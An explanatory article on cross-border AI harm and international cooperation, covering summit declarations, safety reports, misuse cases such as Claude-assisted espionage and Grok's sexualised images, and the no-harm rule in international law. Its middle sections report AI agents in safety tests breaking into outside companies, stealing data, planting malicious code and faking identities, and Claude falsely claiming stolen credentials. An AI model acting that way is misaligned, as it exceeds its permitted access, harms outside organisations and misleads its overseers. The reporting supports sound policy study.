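# Cross-border harm from AI as a reason for international cooperation on AI safety

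## What is cross-border AI harm, and who cites it as a reason to cooperate?

Cross-border AI harm, also called transboundary AI harm, is harm that people in one country suffer from an AI model or system built, hosted or used in another. For example, a company in one country trains a model and sells access to it over the internet. A fraud gang in a second country uses the model to write convincing messages that claim to be from a bank, and pensioners in a third lose their savings. The police where the pensioners live cannot arrest the gang on their own, and the regulator there has little say over how the company tests its model or screens its customers. Since 2023, governments, scientists and the heads of AI companies have argued that such risks give countries a reason to study AI together and cooperate on its safety.

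In international law, the state of origin is the country whose territory or jurisdiction the harmful activity comes from, and the affected state is the country where the harm occurs. These terms belong to a body of law that includes the no-harm rule, a duty on states to prevent significant harm to other states. With AI, more than one country can fit the definition of the state of origin. In the fraud case, the company's country and the gang's country both could, and so could a fourth country if the servers are there. Economists would call the pensioners' losses a cross-border externality, a cost that falls on people abroad and that the country or company causing it does not bear.

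Harm that crosses a border is different from harm that occurs in many countries. Suppose hospitals in thirty countries each train a diagnostic tool on their own patchy records, and all thirty tools miss the same disease. Each government might learn from the others, but it can fix its own hospitals without their help, unlike the pensioners' government, which needs help from abroad. Other cases are mixed. If a foreign company's chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, the harm comes from abroad, but the user's own government can still fine the company's local business or ban the product. The definition therefore includes some harms for which cooperation is a convenience and others for which an affected state has no good substitute. People who cite "global" AI risks don't always make clear which kind they mean.

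### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) says that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", and so are "best addressed through international cooperation". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to it in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park. New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories were mainly concerned with "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide range of tasks and underlies chatbots and software agents. They worried about deliberate misuse and about developers losing control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

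The signatories offered little argument for that "and so" and did not explain what makes a risk international. The term would cover both a model that people abroad can misuse and the same problem arising in every country at once.

The signatories' agenda has two parts. The first is to identify risks of shared concern and build a shared, evidence-based understanding of them, which they promised to maintain as capabilities grow. The second is policy, where each country kept its freedom. The signatories spoke of "respective risk-based policies" and accepted that these may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. The qualifiers "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in a fairly short text. No signatory promised to warn another about a dangerous model, to let foreign experts test one, or to compensate anybody. The governments used their strongest language about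 responsibility for frontier AI companies, which they expected to test and evaluate their systems. The British government told the UK Parliament of a similarly modest commitment, to collaborate further on a shared understanding of the risks.

### The International AI Safety Report

The countries acted quickly on the evidence half of the agenda. On the summit's second day, they agreed to support an independent and inclusive assessment of the science, according to the UK Government's (2023) statement as chair. This became the International AI Safety Report, in which experts from many countries review the evidence on AI risks to inform governments but leave the choice of policy to them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

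Governments nominate advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* but do not write it. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) lists an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. China's nominee came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the American one from the Department of Commerce. A separate team of independent experts led by Bengio wrote the report, with full discretion over its content. According to the second edition, the panel gave only technical feedback. A government could therefore dispute a sentence through its nominee but could not remove it.

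Neither edition recommends specific policies. The most likely explanation is that the governments at Bletchley had agreed to share evidence but kept policy decisions for themselves. Recommending legislation would have gone beyond what they asked for, and would probably have made it harder to get the United States and China onto the same panel. As a result, a minister can learn from the report that a risk is serious, but not what the country where it originates should do for the people it affects.

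The two editions treat borders differently. In the 2025 forewords, the case for an international effort rests on the Bletchley mandate and on scientific uncertainty: experts disagree, capabilities are moving fast, and governments need a common reference point. That edition also has sections on cyber offence, single points of failure, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. All three matter for cross-border harm, but the forewords do not base the case for cooperation on them.

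Under the heading "Cross-border challenges complicate AI governance", Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that harm may occur outside the country where developers built the system, though they also list the drawbacks of coordination. Countries might pool evidence simply because research is expensive and the subject is hard. Cross-border harm gives governments a different reason to talk, because better evidence in the affected country may not be enough when the power to prevent the harm lies in another.

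In other respects the second edition is narrower. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to focus on risks from frontier AI, partly to complement a new United Nations scientific panel. Single points of failure no longer have their own section. The United States nominated an adviser for 2025 but is not on the 2026 list of nominating countries. Its absence is awkward for a project about shared risk because American companies build many of the models in question.

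### The argument in 2026

The UN General Assembly created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's first findings on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. The UN expects a full report in 2027.

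The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum on "transboundary risks of this scale", but the panel did not try to measure how much AI harm crosses borders. Many of the harms it describes, such as chatbots that encourage suicidal users or systems that discriminate, occur in many countries but don't necessarily cross borders. The panel also cites research that found 82 deepfakes of public figures across 38 countries in a single year. This is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't show whether the deepfakes were made abroad or in the same country as their targets.

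The panel has firmer evidence that few countries can act where the models are developed. By its figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Most UN members depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect. The panel adds that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. For example, a scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language. A government there could see the damage but have almost no influence over the model involved.

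The panel draws fairly mild conclusions. It says that coordinated action on shared standards could help avoid a race to the bottom between companies and between countries, and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks among developers, governments and scientists. Like the safety report, the panel does not prescribe policy. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it does not discuss autonomous weapons, although they are one of the clearest cases of cross-border harm.

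By September the panel's language was stronger. Over the summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and the panel made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief. The brief, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warned that a local failure could spread across national boundaries and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. But OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the breach is better evidence that agents can get out of a test environment than that the damage spreads abroad.

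Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the brief on other grounds. They think the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about the model and neglected corporate liability, a tried and tested remedy. If they are right, ordinary courts and regulators in the state of origin could address much of the problem. That would weaken the case for new international mechanisms, but a victim abroad would still depend on those courts and regulators being willing to act.

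The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has the more practical aim of agreeing on what researchers should work on. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the current version after a meeting in Singapore in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of rival American and Chinese companies. They argue that many society-wide AI risks are global and so "can only be addressed by coalitions of companies or countries". Later in the same summary, they make the weaker claim that coalitions are "usually" the best way to address AI risks. The first claim implies that a country acting alone will fail against many of the risks, while the second implies only that it will usually do less well than it could have.

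The stronger claim is most plausible for open-weight models. The Singapore group notes that once a developer has published the weights, the risks spread internationally and irreversibly, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. The state of origin has its best chance to act before release, because afterwards it is in much the same position as every other state. The group estimates that these models trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 12 months, so a capability found only in a closed model today may be available to download within a year.

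The group concludes that countries and companies should share information and collaborate on safety research, for example through shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. It argues that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". This is more plausible for methods of testing models than for details of a company's latest security breach, and the group does make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. It also stresses that the consensus is a scientific document, not a policy one.

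Bengio went much further when he spoke for himself. On 23 September 2026, France convened a ministerial meeting of the UN Security Council, which the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as the Council's first on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. (Australia's prime minister revealed that day that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, which fits the definition more closely than the Hugging Face breach.) In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio told the members that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone". He wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design, licences for frontier AI, and compulsory liability insurance.

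Some of the measures on that list don't require international cooperation. A country could introduce licences and insurance by itself, and might have reason to do so to protect its own citizens, but a common definition of an incident is useful only if several countries adopt it. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, so their endorsements are not fully independent, although each involves dozens of other scientists.

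The company executives at the meeting asked for some of the same things. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring what models can do and for fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments and a system for notifying others of incidents that matter for global security. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had been the victim in July, suggested that developers should have to share the full traces of their agents' actions. He also warned against basing decisions on fear and science fiction. All three run businesses that such rules would affect, but incident reporting is also supported by Bengio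 and by people who otherwise agree on little.

Governments were further apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that China called for shared global governance. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) had reported a similar American rejection of centralised control at the Council a year earlier. Even so, the Center on International Cooperation listed a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among that week's developments, so American resistance to global governance evidently left some room for cooperation with the country's main rival.

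## How does AI built in one country harm people in another?

AI built in one country can harm people in another in three main ways: someone can misuse a model, the model can fail in a place that relies on it, or it can spread false information. The evidence is strongest for misuse. For failures and false information, it is easier to show that something went wrong than that it harmed people in another country. Cooperation on AI incidents depends on knowing where an incident began and who was hurt, and the public record is often vague on both.

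### Misuse

Most people who use a leading AI model do so over the internet, while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Because their requests go through those servers, the developer can watch for suspicious requests, refuse them, close an account or tighten the safeguards for every user at once, whatever country the user is in.

The American company Anthropic has reported using this control, though only after some of the damage was done. According to its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The operators claimed to be security professionals testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work,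 while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and, over the next ten days, banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and contacted the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

Anthropic's account is good evidence that people can misuse a model across borders, but weaker evidence of how much damage they did. It doesn't identify the victims, their countries or where the operators were. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it recommends AI for cyber defence. Still, a company has little obvious reason to invent a story in which its own product breaks into government agencies. The account also includes some unflattering details, such as Claude's incorrect reports that it had obtained working credentials.

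If the group had used an open-weight model, the developer would have had no accounts to ban. Anyone with a copy of such a model can run or retrain it on their own machines without going through the developer. Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down the copies they host, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. But a determined user can look elsewhere or may already have a copy. Users can also keep running the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one.

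A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data before releasing a model. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. A country whose citizens only download the finished model can't do this filtering itself. It might not want to stop the release either, because open weights let poorer countries adapt a model to their own languages and keep sensitive data at home. Theft of a closed model's weights would create much the same problem as a release, but as of December 2025 there was no publicly confirmed case.

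The dispute over Grok in January 2026 involved many more victims. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company, and it has a public account on his social network, X. From late December, users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) describes a musician in Rio de Janeiro who had posted a New Year's Eve picture of herself with her cat. Nearly naked versions soon spread, and when she protested, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones. The Independent quoted a woman whose gym photos Grok had altered in the same way, and who said the stress had put her parents in hospital.

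*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The researchers ran AI classifiers on 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group that Musk has sued, put the number of sexualised images of women, men and children at just over 3 million.

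The centre estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats this as a minimum count of child sexual abuse images, but the centre extrapolated it from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which is appalling even at the low end. The centre's definition of a sexualised image also included swimwear, and some of the images might not meet every country's legal definition of abuse material.

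These totals don't show where the users or the victims were. The company is American and the musician lives in Brazil, but Reuters does not say where the people who targeted her were. Her case counts as cross-border harm wherever they were, because the tool came from the United States. Their location does matter for enforcement, since the Brazilian police could pursue a user in Rio much more easily than one in Ohio.

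Governments abroad had some power over the company. India gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful content (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok (Michigan Public, 2026). Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue (Ofcom, 2026). X restricted image-making to paying users on 8 January, and the following week it said that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing for any user. Foreign pressure probably contributed to these changes, though the United States had also started an investigation.

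Conger and colleagues found that X's fix did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. X also relied partly on geo-blocking, which disables a feature based on the user's location. Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) cites reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January.

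Even perfect geo-blocking would do little to protect many victims. If Malaysia blocks Grok, people in Malaysia can't easily use it, but someone elsewhere can still make a sexualised image of a Malaysian woman. Ofcom says that British law protects people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October, with no finding on illegal content. The European Commission has also been investigating, and an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect only in December.

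xAI could have acted much earlier. Campaigners warned the company in August 2025 that its image generator was essentially a nudification tool and likely to be misused.

### Failure

A model can also harm people abroad without anyone intending it. Companies and public bodies build products on models from other countries, by connecting to the developer's servers or downloading a copy. If a model has a flaw, the products built on it may have it too.

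Only a few countries supply most of these models. Bengio and colleagues report that 64.5% of the "notable" models developed in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. (They give the rest of the world 12.3%, but the other two figures leave only 11.3%.) The UN panel's counts for 2025 come to about 55% for the United States and 33% for China. If the two sources count models in the same way, China has gained on the United States and the rest of the world's share has barely changed. These shares are only a rough guide to dependence, because one popular model can have more users than dozens of others combined.

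Suppose a widely used model consistently misreads one kind of medical dosage. It might be running in hospital software in Kenya, a pharmacy app in Poland and an insurer's claims system in Chile. Each regulator would see a few odd errors in a local product and have no obvious reason to link them to errors abroad. Bengio and colleagues note that even the developer may not know every use of its model, which makes thorough testing before release very difficult. Switching to another supplier might not help, because separately developed models can share weaknesses. A developer can repair a model on its own servers for everyone at once, though the change may disrupt services that rely on the model. Downloaded copies keep the flaw until their users replace them.

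A shared fault could plausibly do serious harm in several countries, but Bengio and colleagues cite no case where this has happened, and there is no well-known example so far. Grok comes closest, since one company's weak safeguards exposed people in many countries to harm within days, but that harm also depended on many users wanting the images.

In the failures that came to light in the summer of 2026, by contrast, AI agents did the damage themselves during safety tests. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems, the earliest in April. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the organisations had not noticed. According to Michigan Public's *Why did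 OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, a model took several hundred rows of data from one company. In another incident, a model put malicious code in a public software library, and the code stole credentials from a security company that downloaded it.

It is unclear whether any of this harm crossed a border. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, and Anthropic did not name the organisations its models had entered. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, places the OpenAI events in the United States. But the entry is a weak source. Its text is AI-generated, and it says that no agents left OpenAI's network even though it lists breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal. It also classes the events as a hazard that caused no harm, which seems inconsistent with a break-in at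 another company.

The harm from the incident with the public software library could easily have spread to other countries, because people anywhere can download from such a library. The clearest cross-border case is still the OpenAI agent's entry into the Australian health database.

(Hugging Face's response crossed a border in a more useful way. Anthropic's models refused to help it analyse the attack, so the company used a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai.)

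In August, Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* reported that American AI agents had taken unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a fictional cybersecurity exercise at Britain's government-run AI Security Institute. Anthropic's agent took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's took the other two. In the worst case, an agent created fake online identities to try to get a person to approve malicious code. The institute had given the agents internet access as part of its normal procedure, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment.

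The institute found no real-world harm, so its tests are evidence of risky behaviour but not of cross-border damage. But if an agent had hurt someone in Canada, Britain could have been a state of origin alongside the United States, because the British government ran the safety test.

The shortage of confirmed cases may partly reflect poor reporting. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A foreign company also can't report a break-in if it doesn't notice it and the developer never tells it.

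### False information

A chatbot can harm people who have never used it by giving false answers about them. In March 2023, lawyers for Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, wrote to OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he was guilty in a bribery scandal. Hood had reported the bribery to the authorities. He threatened to sue for defamation but later dropped the matter.

An American model produced a serious false statement about a named Australian, so this is a straightforward, if small, case of cross-border harm. It is less clear how many people saw the statement, whether they believed it, and whether it damaged his reputation.

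Foreign influence operations raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A government can use a model to write propaganda for readers in another country, or fill the web with false stories in the hope that chatbots will repeat them to users who don't know where they came from. The propagandist, the developer and the reader could be in three different countries.

Bengio and colleagues found that in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at changing people's beliefs. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they also found that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. The experiments don't show how well AI propaganda would work in practice, because researchers can make sure that participants read a text, whereas a propagandist has to find readers and hold their attention. If AI text is only as persuasive as human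 text, its main advantage is that it's cheaper to produce in bulk. The additional propaganda might change more minds, or it might go mostly unread.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh take a firmer view, including information integrity among the areas where AI risks have already caused tangible harm "to a considerable extent". That could well be true of forged images and damaged reputations. But counting fake articles or accounts can't show that a foreign operation changed an election. Researchers would need evidence that voters saw the material, believed it and voted differently as a result.

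### Who could have prevented the harm?

| Case | Model built in | Used from | Harm felt in | Best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | United States | Not disclosed | Several countries, not named | Anthropic |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | United States | Mostly unknown | Brazil and India, among others | xAI |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | United States | United States | United States | OpenAI |
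| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | United States | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic and its testing contractor |
| British safety tests, 2026 | United States | United Kingdom | No harm found | The AI Security Institute and the developers |
| False claims about Brian Hood, 2023 | United States | Probably Australia | Australia | OpenAI |

In most of these cases, an American company had the best chance of preventing the harm, and the US government had the most direct authority over that company. The pattern partly reflects which incidents become public. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several of these themselves, and a similar failure at a less open company might never have become public. The table also leaves out open-weight models. Once a developer has released one, preventing harm falls mainly to whoever can catch the user or protect the victim.

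The state where the user is located can help if it is willing. Brazil could prosecute someone in Rio who made images of a neighbour, but a government that sponsors espionage or propaganda is unlikely to stop its own operation. Affected states can also prevent some of the harm themselves. Anthropic said its models used basic techniques in the three test incidents, such as exploiting weak passwords, and organisations in any country can fix such weaknesses. People whose photographs are already online have no comparable defence against a tool like Grok.

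## Does international law already require states to prevent AI harm abroad?

The no-harm rule, which requires states to take reasonable care to prevent significant harm in other countries, is well established for pollution. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether it covers AI, and no international court has ruled on the question. If the rule covers AI, the United States already has a legal duty to supervise companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to protect people abroad.

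### Where the rule comes from

In the best-known early case, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in western Canada, damaged property across the border in Washington State. The two countries took the dispute to an arbitral tribunal, which held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause injury by fumes in another state. The harm had to be serious and shown by "clear and convincing" evidence. McIntyre (2020) points out in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* that the two governments had already settled the question of Canada's responsibility. The tribunal therefore had little need to decide how careful Canada should have been.

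The Corfu Channel case began when British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said in 1949 that every state has an obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. An affected state can therefore win without proving that the other government did the damage itself, but it must show that the government knew or should have known about the acts that caused it.

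The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, later drafted general articles on preventing transboundary harm. The articles are not a treaty, and the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed no treaty based on them. But courts treat them as useful evidence of the law.

The articles apply to lawful activities within a state's territory, jurisdiction or control that risk causing significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious. The risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster.

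Under the articles, nobody may start such an activity without permission from the state of origin. Before giving it, the state must assess the possible harm abroad. If the risk is significant, it must notify the countries likely to be affected, send them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their reply. Any of the countries can ask for consultations. If they fail to agree, the state of origin can still authorize the activity, but it must take the others' interests into account.

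Governments don't notify each other and wait months before a company releases an AI model, and six months is a long time in this field.

### How much care is enough?

The standard of care is due diligence, so a state can comply with the rule and still be the source of serious harm. What it must do depends partly on what it knew, which the International Law Commission judges by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time. A government can't avoid responsibility by failing to investigate, because it has a continuing duty to find out which activities are dangerous. The duty to prevent harm can also come to cover an activity that was once safe, such as a reservoir that may become dangerous after an earthquake.

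More dangerous activities call for more care, and rich states with capable institutions must do more than poor ones, though every state owes a minimum of vigilance. Weak domestic law is a poor defence. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship for the Confederacy. Britain later argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that this overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend inadequate laws. A government whose laws never required AI companies to test their models would face the same objection.

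In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an authoritative but non-binding advisory opinion on climate change. It held that the no-harm rule can cover a global process to which everybody contributes, rejecting some states' argument that the rule covers only direct harm from one country to another. The Court also held that a risk of significant harm can come from the combined acts of many states and companies, even if it is hard to identify any one state's share.

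Suppose companies in five countries each release an AI model that makes fraud slightly easier. Each government could say that its own company made little difference. The Court's reasoning would weaken that defence, but the Court was discussing the environment throughout, so its reasoning would have to be extended to cover fraud.

The Court also held that scientific uncertainty does not justify waiting when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. A state fails to exercise due diligence if it ignores plausible indications of a risk. The standard becomes stricter as the evidence improves, and for climate change the Court could rely on decades of work by the UN's scientific panel. AI has no evidence base of that quality. But the International AI Safety Report covers AI-assisted cyberattacks, so a government that nominated an adviser to it would find it hard to claim that it was unaware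 of the risk.

### Who is responsible for a hospital attack?

Suppose a company in state A releases a model. A criminal in state B uses it to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and the attack forces a hospital in state C to shut down for a week.

Jurisdiction is fairly easy to establish, since A has authority over the company and B over the criminal. If B's police knew about the criminal and did nothing, C could rely on the Corfu Channel principle without proving anything about the model.

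A fourth state that merely hosts the company's servers would have a better excuse. The drafters of the 2001 articles argued over a similar problem after the gas disaster in Bhopal, India, at a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Pemmaraju (2023) recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that developing countries did not want to answer for risks that only a foreign company understood. An early proposal would have held a state accountable only if it knew of the danger or had the means of knowing. Under a later version, the state was presumed to know unless evidence showed otherwise, which did not satisfy those countries. A small country that hosts a foreign AI company's data centre could make the same complaint.

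The harm is clearly significant if the hospital cancels operations and turns away ambulances. Whether A should have foreseen that harm depends on what was known when the model was released. C has a good case if the company's own tests showed that the model could write working ransomware, but a poor one if the criminal retrained the model in a way nobody had anticipated. If the company still runs the model on its own servers, A can also order the company to act once the danger becomes clear.

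The biggest problem in applying the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm to AI is the phrase "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary and social policy, so it required the damage to follow from the nature of the activity and not from an intervening policy decision. In its example, a stockpile of weapons might explode by accident, which is a physical consequence, but using the weapons in a war takes a separate decision.

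The hospital's patients suffer physical injuries, but the released model resembles the stockpile because it harms them only if somebody decides to attack the hospital. C could reply that a criminal's choice is not a policy decision. The articles would better fit a case in which an AI agent broke into the hospital by itself during a safety test, as happened to other organisations in 2026. Even then, a court might not accept that a program's output is a physical activity.

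The fact that the developer is a private company does little to help A. The Trail smelter was also private. After a chemical spill from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough. A would be responsible for its own failure to regulate, not for everything the company did. If A required serious testing and enforced it, and the criminal still found a way around the safeguards, A has probably met its obligation.

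The duty to notify is difficult to apply, because a model on the internet could be used against almost any country. A state could hardly consult all of them before every release. It would be more practical to publish risk assessments and warn other governments when tests reveal a dangerous capability.

C would probably have the most trouble with causation. To claim compensation from A, it must show that A's lack of care led to the shutdown. The company may have records if the criminal used its servers, but not if he downloaded the model. C would also need to show that the safeguards A failed to require would have stopped him, when he might have succeeded with a different model or without one. The International Court of Justice noted in its climate opinion that scientists can calculate each state's contribution to global emissions, but nobody can measure a model's contribution to a ransomware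 attack in that way.

C's claim is somewhat easier to prove because the International Law Commission puts the greater burden on the state of origin to show that it complied. But McIntyre finds that formal rulings against states are rare even in disputes over shared rivers, where the damage is obvious and its source is fairly easy to identify. C's claim against A looks weak unless A ignored a specific warning.

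### Does the rule cover digital harm?

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, argue that states don't need a new rule for AI because their existing duties apply whatever the technology. The 2001 articles cover only physical consequences, but Coco and Dias see that limit as a practical drafting choice and the underlying no-harm rule as wider. They would apply the rule to a state that lets others use its territory for AI-enabled disinformation campaigns or for the theft of private data abroad.

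Some historical evidence supports Coco and Dias. Early disputes about the rule concerned not only pollution but also hostile propaganda and the treatment of foreigners. A 1936 treaty on broadcasting required its members to prevent broadcasts of incorrect statements likely to harm international understanding. Coco and Dias also cite claims for anxiety about nuclear damage and for the cost of relocating people, but these are weaker support because the anxiety and the relocation result from a physical danger. The treaty may reflect a general duty, or it may show that states thought they needed a special agreement to create one.

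Coco and Dias also think a state should have known about harm from using AI in situations for which it was not trained, because researchers have documented that AI can fail in them. This test for knowledge seems too broad. Nearly every model can fail in some situation, so a government can't tell from that alone which release to stop.

Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. Finland, France and the Netherlands have described it as both a principle and an obligation. Costa Rica goes further and says the duty covers non-physical harm, including disinformation. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that such a binding rule exists. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but it listed this among voluntary norms. The doubters can reasonably argue that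 governments would not call it voluntary if it were already law.

Much of this dispute is about the burden of proof. The doubters look for evidence that states have accepted a duty specific to cyberspace, while Coco and Dias think a general duty applies unless states have excluded it. The climate opinion favours the second approach, since the Court extended an existing rule to climate change without waiting for a new rule. But climate change is an environmental problem, so the Court could draw on decades of environmental law.

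Extending existing law to the hospital case is a smaller step than extending it to disinformation. States already agree that they should not harm patients in other countries, but it is unclear whether damage done through software counts. A duty to stop disinformation would require a government to decide which statements its residents may send abroad. An authoritarian state could then accuse its neighbour of breaking international law by tolerating exiled journalists.

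### The argument from extinction risk

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (*Michigan Journal of International Law*, 2025) that states are already obliged to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that scientists don't agree on the probability, only that it is above zero. But they argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, so uncertainty doesn't justify delay when the harm would be irreversible. They conclude that this principle, together with states' duty under human rights law to protect life, requires states to act against the risk.

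Human rights duties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction, which makes it hard for a patient in C to invoke the right to life against A. The argument about extinction avoids this problem because extinction would kill A's residents too. A would therefore owe the duty to its own population, and everyone else would also benefit from it.

The claim about precaution is weaker. The International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other duties, not as an independent obligation. Druzin and colleagues could accept this and still argue that precaution raises the level of care that the right to life demands. They would also need to show more than a nonzero risk, since a great many technologies carry one. The Court's phrase, "plausible indications of potential risks", is a better threshold. Many AI researchers think that extinction risk from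 AI meets it, and others don't.

Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open what a government must do. One state might require a licence to train the largest models and another might require only testing and incident reports, and both could say they had taken precautions. The argument is more useful against a government that does nothing.

### Who pays the victims?

The hospital could try to sue the criminal, but the police may never identify him. It could sue the company, but it would need a court willing to hear the case, and the judges would have to decide which country's law applied. The company would hold much of the evidence. If the hospital won at home, it might still need a court in A to enforce the judgment. The hospital can't bring an international claim against A itself unless a treaty allows it, and C's government can bring one only if A has accepted the authority of a court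 or tribunal.

The International Law Commission drafted principles on compensation in 2006, but they have the same scope as the 2001 articles and so are also limited to physical consequences. C could not rely on the polluter-pays principle either, because the International Court of Justice found that it does not apply directly between states unless a treaty provides for it.

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks for alternatives in other risky industries. Treaties on nuclear accidents make a reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Under the system based on the Paris Convention, at least €700 million comes from the operator's insurance, another €500 million from the operator's country and €300 million from the member states together. Operators are liable even for accidents caused by terrorist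 attacks. If a similar treaty covered AI developers, the hospital could claim compensation from the company in A without proving carelessness.

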